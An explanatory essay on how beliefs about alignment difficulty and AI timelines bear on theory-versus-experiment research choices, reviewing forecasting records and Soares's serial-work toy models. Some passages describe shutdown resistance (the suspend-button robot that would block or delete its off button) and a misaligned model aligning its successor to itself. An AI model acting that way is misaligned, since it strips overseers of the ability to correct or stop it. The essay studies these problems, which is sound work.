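# How beliefs that AI alignment is very hard but far off shape research priorities

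## The two beliefs and the two kinds of research

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A everyday example is stopping a chatbot from misleading its users. The larger problem concerns systems more capable than their makers, whose work people could no longer check by reading it. Some researchers have long believed that this larger problem is very hard to solve, and some of them have also believed that such systems are decades away. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to decide whether to develop basic theory in the meantime, meant to hold for machines that nobody has built yet, or run experiments on existing AI systems. The two beliefs seem to favor theory, since theory is slow and there seems to be time for it. How strongly they favor it depends on what "far off" and "very hard" mean, and people have used both phrases loosely.

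### How far is "far off"

People try to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* gives the definition that the grant-maker used from 2016: AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord offers more concrete markers. For example, AI would count if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned, or if it had doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold to serve as a deadline, because events are likely to disrupt any plan that matures after it.

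A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People often quote only its median, which hides how wide the distribution is. Ord's median was 2038, but his 80% interval ran from 3 years to 100, so his timeline was neither short nor long in the usual sense. "Far off" can only mean that most of the probability lies decades out, and some of it will nearly always lie closer.

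The usual meaning of "long timelines" has also changed. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an April 2025 essay by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, describes the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short timelines" thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and they wanted to start preparing at once because preparation could itself take years or decades. People with "long timelines" answered that nothing pointed to such AI in the next 30 years or so, and that people should focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance. By Ord's summary of the essay, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. One reader replied that this holds mainly in technology circles, and that two months earlier a room of computational physicists had laughed at the suggestion that AI might soon replace them.

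So a researcher who says today that timelines are long may mean fifteen years, a figure that once alarmed people. Fifteen years is long enough for a doctorate and a research programme after it, but too short for two or three generations of theorists to build on one another's work, which thirty or fifty years might allow.

### Four things that "very hard" can mean

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". (P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers current models fairly well aligned, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he uses the scale to argue that Apollo-level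 difficulty is still quite possible. The scale is useful, but it combines several kinds of difficulty that have different consequences for which research to do and when to start it.

One kind is sheer quantity of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to put person-years on Olah's labels:

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
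| Rocketry to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| Alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The essay's author got these numbers by asking chatbots for rough estimates. The answers for alignment differed several-fold, so only the orders of magnitude deserve any weight. Nearly all of the effort on Apollo, more than three million person-years, came between 1958 and 1972, after the United States government had decided to pay for it. A problem that is hard only because it is big can wait for a late surge of money and people like this one, but the surge may not come. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues against Hubinger that even this milder difficulty would probably be fatal unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously.

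A problem can also be hard because it requires a long chain of steps, each depending on the result before it. Such work takes serial time, meaning calendar time that a larger staff cannot shorten. Thermodynamics may be an example. In the same estimates, the science behind steam-engine safety took only 500 to 1,200 person-years, at most about 8% of the total, yet it was spread over the sixty years from 1820 to 1880. The work may not have needed all sixty years, since few people worked on the subject and a larger group might have finished sooner. But where such a chain does exist, a late surge of money won't speed it up, and the only way to finish in time is to start early.

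For other problems, researchers lack the right concepts. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on alignment theory, proposed a test for this in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The test is whether anyone could write the program if they had an arbitrarily large computer. Someone could do this for chess, by having the program search every line of play to the end and work backwards. Nobody could have given that answer before Claude Shannon's founding paper on computer chess, and faster machines would not have helped. Soares thought alignment was where chess had been before Shannon's paper. Even with unlimited computing power, Soares could not have specified a system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

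A missing concept can look simple once somebody has found it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gives an example from machine learning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Most neural networks used a curved function called a sigmoid inside each artificial neuron for decades before the field discovered and adopted max(*x*, 0), which is about the simplest alternative and works much better. Person-years are a poor measure of such problems. P versus NP has received less work than steam-engine safety and remains open, and another thousand mathematicians might or might not have solved it.

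The last kind of difficulty is having few chances to correct a mistake. Soares compares advanced AI with a space probe, which engineers can repair from the ground only if the parts that receive and apply repairs already work. Yudkowsky's case for pessimism rests largely on this difficulty. He argues that none of the listed obstacles would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties that phrase to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

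People easily confuse this with a shortage of time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses the example of an asteroid to explain the difference. If engineers can send several missions to deflect it, observing each before launching the next, they face a time limit. If they can only build a shield close to Earth, they won't learn whether it works until the impact, however many years they had to build it. More time clearly helps the first group, but it helps the second only if they can learn about shields from something other than the asteroid.

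People disagree about whether alignment allows learning of that sort. In the same discussion, readers quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error before any critical try. Yudkowsky's defenders accept that people will learn something but doubt that it will be enough. A reader of Hubinger's essay goes further than Christiano and argues that AI can fail many times, as bridges have, and that engineers will learn from each failure, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger agrees that a sudden takeover by one model is unlikely, but worries that developers will use a misaligned model to help design its successor, and that it will align the successor to itself. The mistake would then pass from model to model without any visible failure to learn from.

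### Foundational and empirical work

Foundational work is research into the concepts and theory of minds, goals and learning, meant to hold for systems that do not exist yet. One example is a theory of how an agent should reason about itself. Textbook decision theory treats the decision-maker as separate from the world it acts on, but an AI system may have to predict its own behaviour or decide whether to accept a change to its own program.

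Soares works through a small case of this, the suspend button. A robot has the task of filling a cauldron, and pressing a button should make it stop. If the robot simply maximises its expected score for a full cauldron, it has a reason to stop anybody from pressing the button, because a suspended robot fills nothing. A good design would let operators switch between a normal goal and a suspend goal. It would give the robot no incentive to influence which goal is active, and it would give the robot an incentive to keep the switch in working order. An obvious repair is to add a correction θ to the robot's score whenever the button is on:

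θ = (best expected score under the normal goal) − (best expected score under the suspend goal)

Suppose the expected score is 0.9 for the best plan for filling the cauldron and 1 for the best plan for suspending. Then θ is −0.1, and the robot expects 0.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore gains nothing by pressing or guarding the button, and loses nothing if the button stops working. The formula is equivalent to telling the robot that nobody will ever press the button, so it would approve an update that deletes the button's code, or build helper programs that ignore the button. As of 2017, Soares knew of no method that met all the conditions.

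Such a result is attractive because it doesn't depend on any particular hardware or training method. It does assume that the future system will resemble a maximiser of expected score. The reader who disputed Hubinger's case denies that present models resemble one, and holds that they reason from patterns learned from human text rather than from a utility function.

Empirical work tests and improves alignment methods on current AI systems. The standard example is training a model from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and researchers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers can measure the outcome within weeks and try again. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad. Hubinger expects it to fail once systems do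 things too complex for reviewers to follow, and says the field has barely encountered that situation yet. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman.

An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the world had perhaps 300 alignment researchers, criticized both camps. It said that many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real machine-learning models, and that others were refining techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. Both criticisms concern transfer, meaning how well results from present systems or theories apply to later ones. Foundational work does not automatically transfer better, although its practitioners aim for generality.

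A fair amount of research belongs to both kinds. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and they look in present models for mechanisms that later ones may share. Hubinger also wants a science of generalisation, which would use a model's training procedure to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. To develop it, researchers would build "model organisms", models they deliberately misalign to study the fault. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts parts of learning theory, the mathematics of how and why neural networks learn, as alignment work and compares their role to that of thermodynamics in making steam engines safe.

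### Crossing difficulty with distance

If alignment is fairly easy and transformative AI is near, the sensible work is mostly empirical, such as finding faults in current models, training them away, and making sure companies do this. If alignment is fairly easy and transformative AI is decades off, there is little reason to specialise in alignment now, since later engineers can solve the problem on the systems they have then. If alignment is very hard and transformative AI is near, there is no time to finish long theoretical programmes, which favours work on the most advanced systems available and attempts to gain more time. If alignment is very hard but transformative AI is far off, foundational work seems to be favoured, because there is time for slow research and today's systems will be obsolete before transformative AI arrives.

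That last inference is weaker than it looks, because distance supports waiting at least as well as it supports starting early. The choice depends on the lead time, which is how long before people need a solution the work must begin. If transformative AI is forty years away, work on a problem that takes fifteen years can wait for twenty-five, but work on one that takes fifty should have started ten years ago. The belief that alignment is very hard doesn't settle which case applies, unless the difficulty consists of many steps that must be done in order.

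Soares wanted to "do the legwork as early as possible", partly because early results could steer AI development towards designs easier to align. Ord adds that training students and founding research fields take years to produce benefits, and that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. The case for waiting starts from nearsightedness. People cannot see distant problems clearly, so early work on them loses value. Ord points out that nine years before the essay there were no large language models. A theorist in 2016 trying to anticipate the systems of 2026 would have had to guess their basic design. Someone who waits can see the design, has better tools, and can drop the questions that turned out not to matter.

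Believing that alignment is very hard also doesn't by itself favor theoretical research. Soares in 2017 and Hubinger in 2025 both thought alignment was hard, for partly similar reasons, including the danger of having to get a system right on the first attempt. Soares concluded that the field needed formal concepts, while Hubinger mostly prioritized experiments on trained models, chosen to resemble the hard cases as closely as possible before those cases arise. They differed partly because Hubinger had language models to experiment on and Soares did not. The rest of the difference is a disagreement about whether the main obstacle is a lack of concepts or a lack of opportunities to test.

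A person whose median estimate is decades away still gives some probability to early arrival, and has to compare the leverage of their effort in each case. Leverage is the good that a unit of work does if a given timeline is correct. Ord thinks the professional AI-safety community already leans heavily towards early arrival. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, complains that people working to reduce existential risk overemphasise plans that help only if human-level AI comes within ten years. Neither claim shows that the neglected long-term work should be foundational, since a ten-year programme of experiments also produces its benefits late.

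## How well experts have predicted the timing of AI

Researchers have been making forecasts about AI since the field began, and in the most famous early ones they expected progress far too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's passed in the 1990s, on a generous count of a generation.

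In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. The writer Charles Platt had similarly observed that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away, a pattern now called Platt's law. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander explains the appeal of this answer. Thirty years falls within the listeners' lifetimes but probably after the end of the forecaster's career. It is also far enough away that nobody asks which current research will lead there, and near enough that the forecaster doesn't have to name an insurmountable obstacle.

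If people pick dates in this way, we learn little from a forecast of "decades away", because they would say it in any decade. One way to check whether they do is to ask experts about many nearer events as well, then repeat the same questions later.

### The 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines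 can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Patrick Levermore (2023) gives the median forecast for this as 2056. The survey's own papers give 2061, which comes from averaging curves fitted to each person's answers.

Nobody can grade the forecast for 2056 yet, but Levermore graded the 32 narrow tasks in February 2023 using the Brier score, a measure of how far a set of probabilities lies from what happened:

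Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who is certain and always right scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who answers at random scores about 0.33.

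The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore then recalculated the score with every predicted wait lengthened or shortened. It worsened to about 0.26 when the waits were multiplied by 1.5 and to 0.29 when they were divided by 1.5. Even a factor of 1.2 worsened it in both directions. By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were.

The forecasts did well on the overall pace of progress, but less well on which tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which yields the same nine expected successes, would have scored about 0.22, almost as good. Four of the eight tasks that the researchers gave at least a 50% chance had happened, as had six of the other 24. Levermore found that randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks raised the score to 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which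 areas would move fastest. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

The method was also rough. If researchers gave a task 10% by year three and 50% by year ten, Levermore counted their forecast as 10%, which makes them look more cautious than they were. Deciding whether a task had become feasible also took judgement. Levermore counted the history essay as not yet done, but Alexander judged that AI had managed it in 2023, the year the researchers had predicted. Alexander, who graded only the 50% dates, found six too early and six too late.

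In early 2023 there was a reasonable case for trusting these experts. But all of the evidence for it came from events less than seven years after the survey, and the forecast that matters for choosing research was about events forty years away.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and this time the predictions proved inaccurate. By Alexander's count, AI could do nine of the tasks earlier than the researchers expected, and none later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

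AI had already done some of the tasks before the 2022 survey. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and the judges Alexander consulted agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone. Grace kept the question so that the two surveys would match, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that AI would reach the milestone in 2027. They also predicted that AI would write simple Python programs in 2025, although it had done so in 2021.

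It may be unfair to hold these errors against the researchers, because people asked when something will happen may assume they have misunderstood the question if it already has. ChatGPT provides a fairer test, since OpenAI released it about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had predicted were four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

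Alexander's explanation is that the researchers were partly choosing a number of years that sounded right rather than predicting a date. In both surveys they put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and very hard ones about fifty. If they had been predicting dates, the dates should have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022 unless there was news. If they had only been choosing a number of years, every date should have moved six years later. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. On this account the good score in 2016 was partly luck, because AI happened to manage the medium tasks roughly when the researchers had said it would. The same habit produced bad predictions in 2022, when AI was only months from managing those tasks.

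The third survey, in October 2023, was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers. They asked about full human-level performance in two ways, once about every task and once about every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
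|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed AI researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years closer in a little over one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released during that shorter period. Grace and colleagues note that the answers cannot be a reliable guide to the truth, since the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

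The difference between the two columns is larger than any change within either one. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers' forecast for every occupation is about seventy years later than their forecast for every task. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation question came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about these jobs may have made people more cautious.

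Forecasts also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. People don't firmly hold a belief that doubles or halves with the phrasing of the question, and it would be a mistake to plan a research programme around its median.

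Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 individual tasks and later for 11. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. Fifteen had moved later, even though the surveyed researchers now expected human-level AI sooner.

### Forecasting tournaments

Perhaps AI researchers are the wrong people to ask. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

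| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Whatever made language models improve faster than expected probably affected all four results, so the failures are not independent. They are better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI than of a general inability to forecast.

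The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture more than thirty times as much in 2024 as they did. Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than simply extending the existing trend.

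In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, the direction of forecasters' errors depended on what they were predicting. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of the questions about computing power and papers had much to do with AI. One, for example, concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

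Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where five benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
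| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and two were too low, including the Cybench forecast, which was 20 percentage points too low. This is impressive given how much some of these scores changed in a year, but the forecasters had recent trends to work from and were predicting only one year ahead. They were also an unusual group. Most had joined through outreach by the AI Digest, a project that publishes explainers about AI, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

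The same people did worse at predicting the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Accurate forecasts of test scores therefore don't guarantee accurate timelines for transformative AI, which concern when AI will change the world.

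*AI 2027*, a much bolder forecast published in April 2025, erred in the other direction over the same year, predicting faster progress than occurred. The scenario described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Two of its authors graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Software benchmarks and company valuations had lagged behind the scenario, while revenue had grown slightly faster.

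So far, accuracy on such questions hasn't identified the people whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the benchmarks about equally well. Epoch suggests this may be partly because people with long timelines agree with others about how quickly benchmark scores will rise, but doubt that high scores mean AI is close to replacing human workers.

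### A famous problem falls early

Mathematics is a harder test because the forecasts reach further ahead. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, as the most important open ones in the field, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations how likely AI was to solve one, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2023 had given AI even odds of achieving a feat of this kind within 27 years, or by about 2050.

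The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, fell to a proof made with AI in November 2026.

This doesn't refute the 60% forecast, since a success in 2026 is also a success by 2040. It doesn't strictly refute the 2023 survey either, but it can make some forecasts look better than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that a forecaster thought success equally likely in each year until it happened. Then 60% over fifteen years is about 6% a year, so the median expert would have been surprised, though not astonished, to see it in the first year. A forecast of 81% is roughly 10% a year, and one of 30% is a little over 2%. The early proof therefore favours the optimistic quarter of the panel over the sceptical quarter by about four to one. That is useful evidence, but someone who had good reasons for the lower figure could still reasonably keep some of their doubt.

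In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of proving theorems fit for the best mathematics journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. Someone who read only the median would have expected this to take half a century, and would have missed that the researchers thought it could happen within ten years, as it did.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Several prominent forecasters have recently moved their dates much closer. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One milestone its members forecast is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's timelines had become only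 slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

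The simplest extrapolations of the new trend put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their August model that matched the estimated speed-up, the median was February 2027. These results depend heavily on one estimate of one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall factor were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, the argument for such a large change would be much weaker. The forecasters also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

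Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

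Many experts still think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports new forecasts, made in April and May 2026, from the same panel that gave 60% to a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while the superforecasters said 2047. The panel's definition is demanding, since it requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the human's cost. This definition explains some of the gap between 2050 and 2027, because an AI that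 could replace AI researchers might still fall short in other occupations.

The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach such agreement this century. Including it moves the overall median into the later 2050s and lowers the panel's chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to about 20%.

These experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and at least one of their near-term forecasts was soon nearly met. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed METR had measured just over 3 hours for a new Anthropic model.

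Some people have argued for long timelines in more depth than a survey answer allows. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly defended a timeline of several decades. According to Epoch, he differs from forecasters like Lifland mainly over how much can be inferred about real work from benchmark scores. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that the case for imminent superintelligence combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept the first kind and still reject the second. Rising benchmark scores are strong evidence about direction but weaker evidence about speed, because the remaining steps may include some that no benchmark measures.

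### What the errors support

Even if experts have usually been too slow, subtracting ten years from their dates or halving the remaining time is not a reliable fix, because the right correction has kept changing. The 2016 survey's dates needed no correction, since moving them by a factor of 1.5 either way made the score worse. The 2022 survey's dates needed to be several years earlier. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading implied that the schedule in *AI 2027* should be stretched by about half, but by November the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of that scenario.

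Alexander warned in 2023 against using the unreliability of forecasts to move the date only in the direction one already favours. People who expect AI late say that forecasters fall for hype, while those who expect it soon say that forecasters are always caught unprepared. Both may be right about particular forecasters. But forecasters have usually considered these biases already, so an outsider who adjusts for them again is replacing their judgement with a quick guess.

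The warning has limits. Alexander's best guess was that transformative AI would arrive 10 to 40 years from 2023, with a wide margin of error on both sides, and if the AI Futures Project is right, it will arrive several years before that range begins. Most of the large forecasting errors since 2022 have also been in the direction of expecting progress to be too slow, at least for what AI systems can do. It therefore seems reasonable to expect transformative AI somewhat earlier than the surveys suggest, but not to calculate how much earlier with a formula, especially one that applies errors about mathematics contests to the transformation of the world economy.

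The evidence better supports widening the distribution. Modern expert forecasts are less than thirty years old, so nobody has been able to grade one over that span. The forecasts that people have graded covered one to ten years, and several missed by more than the forecasters thought at all likely. Uncertainty about a date thirty years away should be greater still. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years fits this record better than a narrow band around any single date, such as 2050, would.

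The most doubtful part of the belief that AI is far off is the confidence that it will not come soon. On the 2026 panel's figures, which are among the most conservative of the recent ones, a theorist who begins a fifteen-year research programme has a more than one in five chance of seeing AGI arrive before finishing it. The record also doesn't justify ruling out an arrival as late as 2060, since Simon and Minsky, who wrongly predicted that AI would come soon, were also confident and could also point to recent progress.

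## Whether a hard problem needs an early start

Events may overtake a fifteen-year programme of theory before it finishes, so starting one makes sense only if nobody could do the same work faster later. According to the lead-time argument, nobody could, because alignment needs new concepts and each step in finding them depends on the one before, so extra people would not speed up the work by much. On this view, the work must begin long before most people see a need for it, because too few years will remain once the need is obvious.

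MIRI made an early version of this argument in the "Why Start Now?" section of its technical research agenda. It warned that developers might build a smarter-than-human system using methods that worked for reasons they did not understand, and that anyone would then be unlikely to succeed in aligning it. MIRI concluded that a formal theory of alignment had to come before the design decisions. It accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that failing to prepare was a much larger risk. This argument is about the order of the work, and a theory that takes three years to develop can still come first if people start fairly late. Nate Soares later used a toy model to add a claim about how long the work takes.

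### Soares's toy model

Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on these four pieces at the same time, but each piece takes at least 25 years.

The four long pieces are only a tenth of the labour, but they determine when the project finishes. Forty people could complete it in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on everything else. With a staff of 184, the other 900 person-years of work would take five years, but the long pieces would take another twenty, and even a staff of ten thousand could not finish the project sooner.

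If AGI is 26 years away, the project has one year to spare. If something then brings AGI two years closer, only 24 years remain and the project fails, even if the same thing also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares devised the model to make this point to researchers who defended work that made AI more capable by saying that it advanced alignment even more. Soares replied that they were using up scarce calendar time to gain person-years, which were not scarce.

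Soares also imagines a researcher who answers that alignment will attract much more money and talent once there is a dangerous system to study. Soares expects at most a few years to remain by then, which might be enough for the 900 person-years of work but not for the long pieces.

Soares assumed these numbers rather than measuring them. He says the real picture is more complex and considers 25 years optimistic. The argument depends on how long the longest piece takes and whether more people could shorten it.

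### Why theory might be serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is observing AI systems. If researchers had good tools for looking inside an artificial mind, many people could each study a different part of it. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts. He doubts that anyone could have arrived at general relativity, or at Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without one researcher spending years rebuilding the basic ideas.

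In the worst case, the problem takes more than one generation of researchers to solve. Soares thinks that technical fields often form around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns the subject through those concepts, understands it well enough to see what is wrong with them, and is still young enough to replace them. Soares sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. A field that needed to repeat this process three times could hardly do so in five years, however important it had become.

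Soares also reports that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many researchers would not finish the work in about a quarter of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano pursue programmes that do not speed each other up, and three later researchers whom Soares names each went in another direction. Assistants might double one such researcher's speed. Soares tried several ways to get research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed. In a second toy model, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, no matter how many others join.

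That conclusion depends on every approach taking the same 30 years. If each researcher instead had the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years, ten working independently would expect the first success after three years, which is as good as perfect stacking. Real research may fall between these two cases. If each approach needs 15 years of study and then a lucky break that takes another 15 on average, one researcher expects to take 30 years, ten expect 16.5, and a hundred expect just over 15. Adding people shortens the wait for the lucky break but not the years of study. Soares's argument therefore depends on that minimum period of study being long, and the fact that a few researchers have different programmes does not show that it is.

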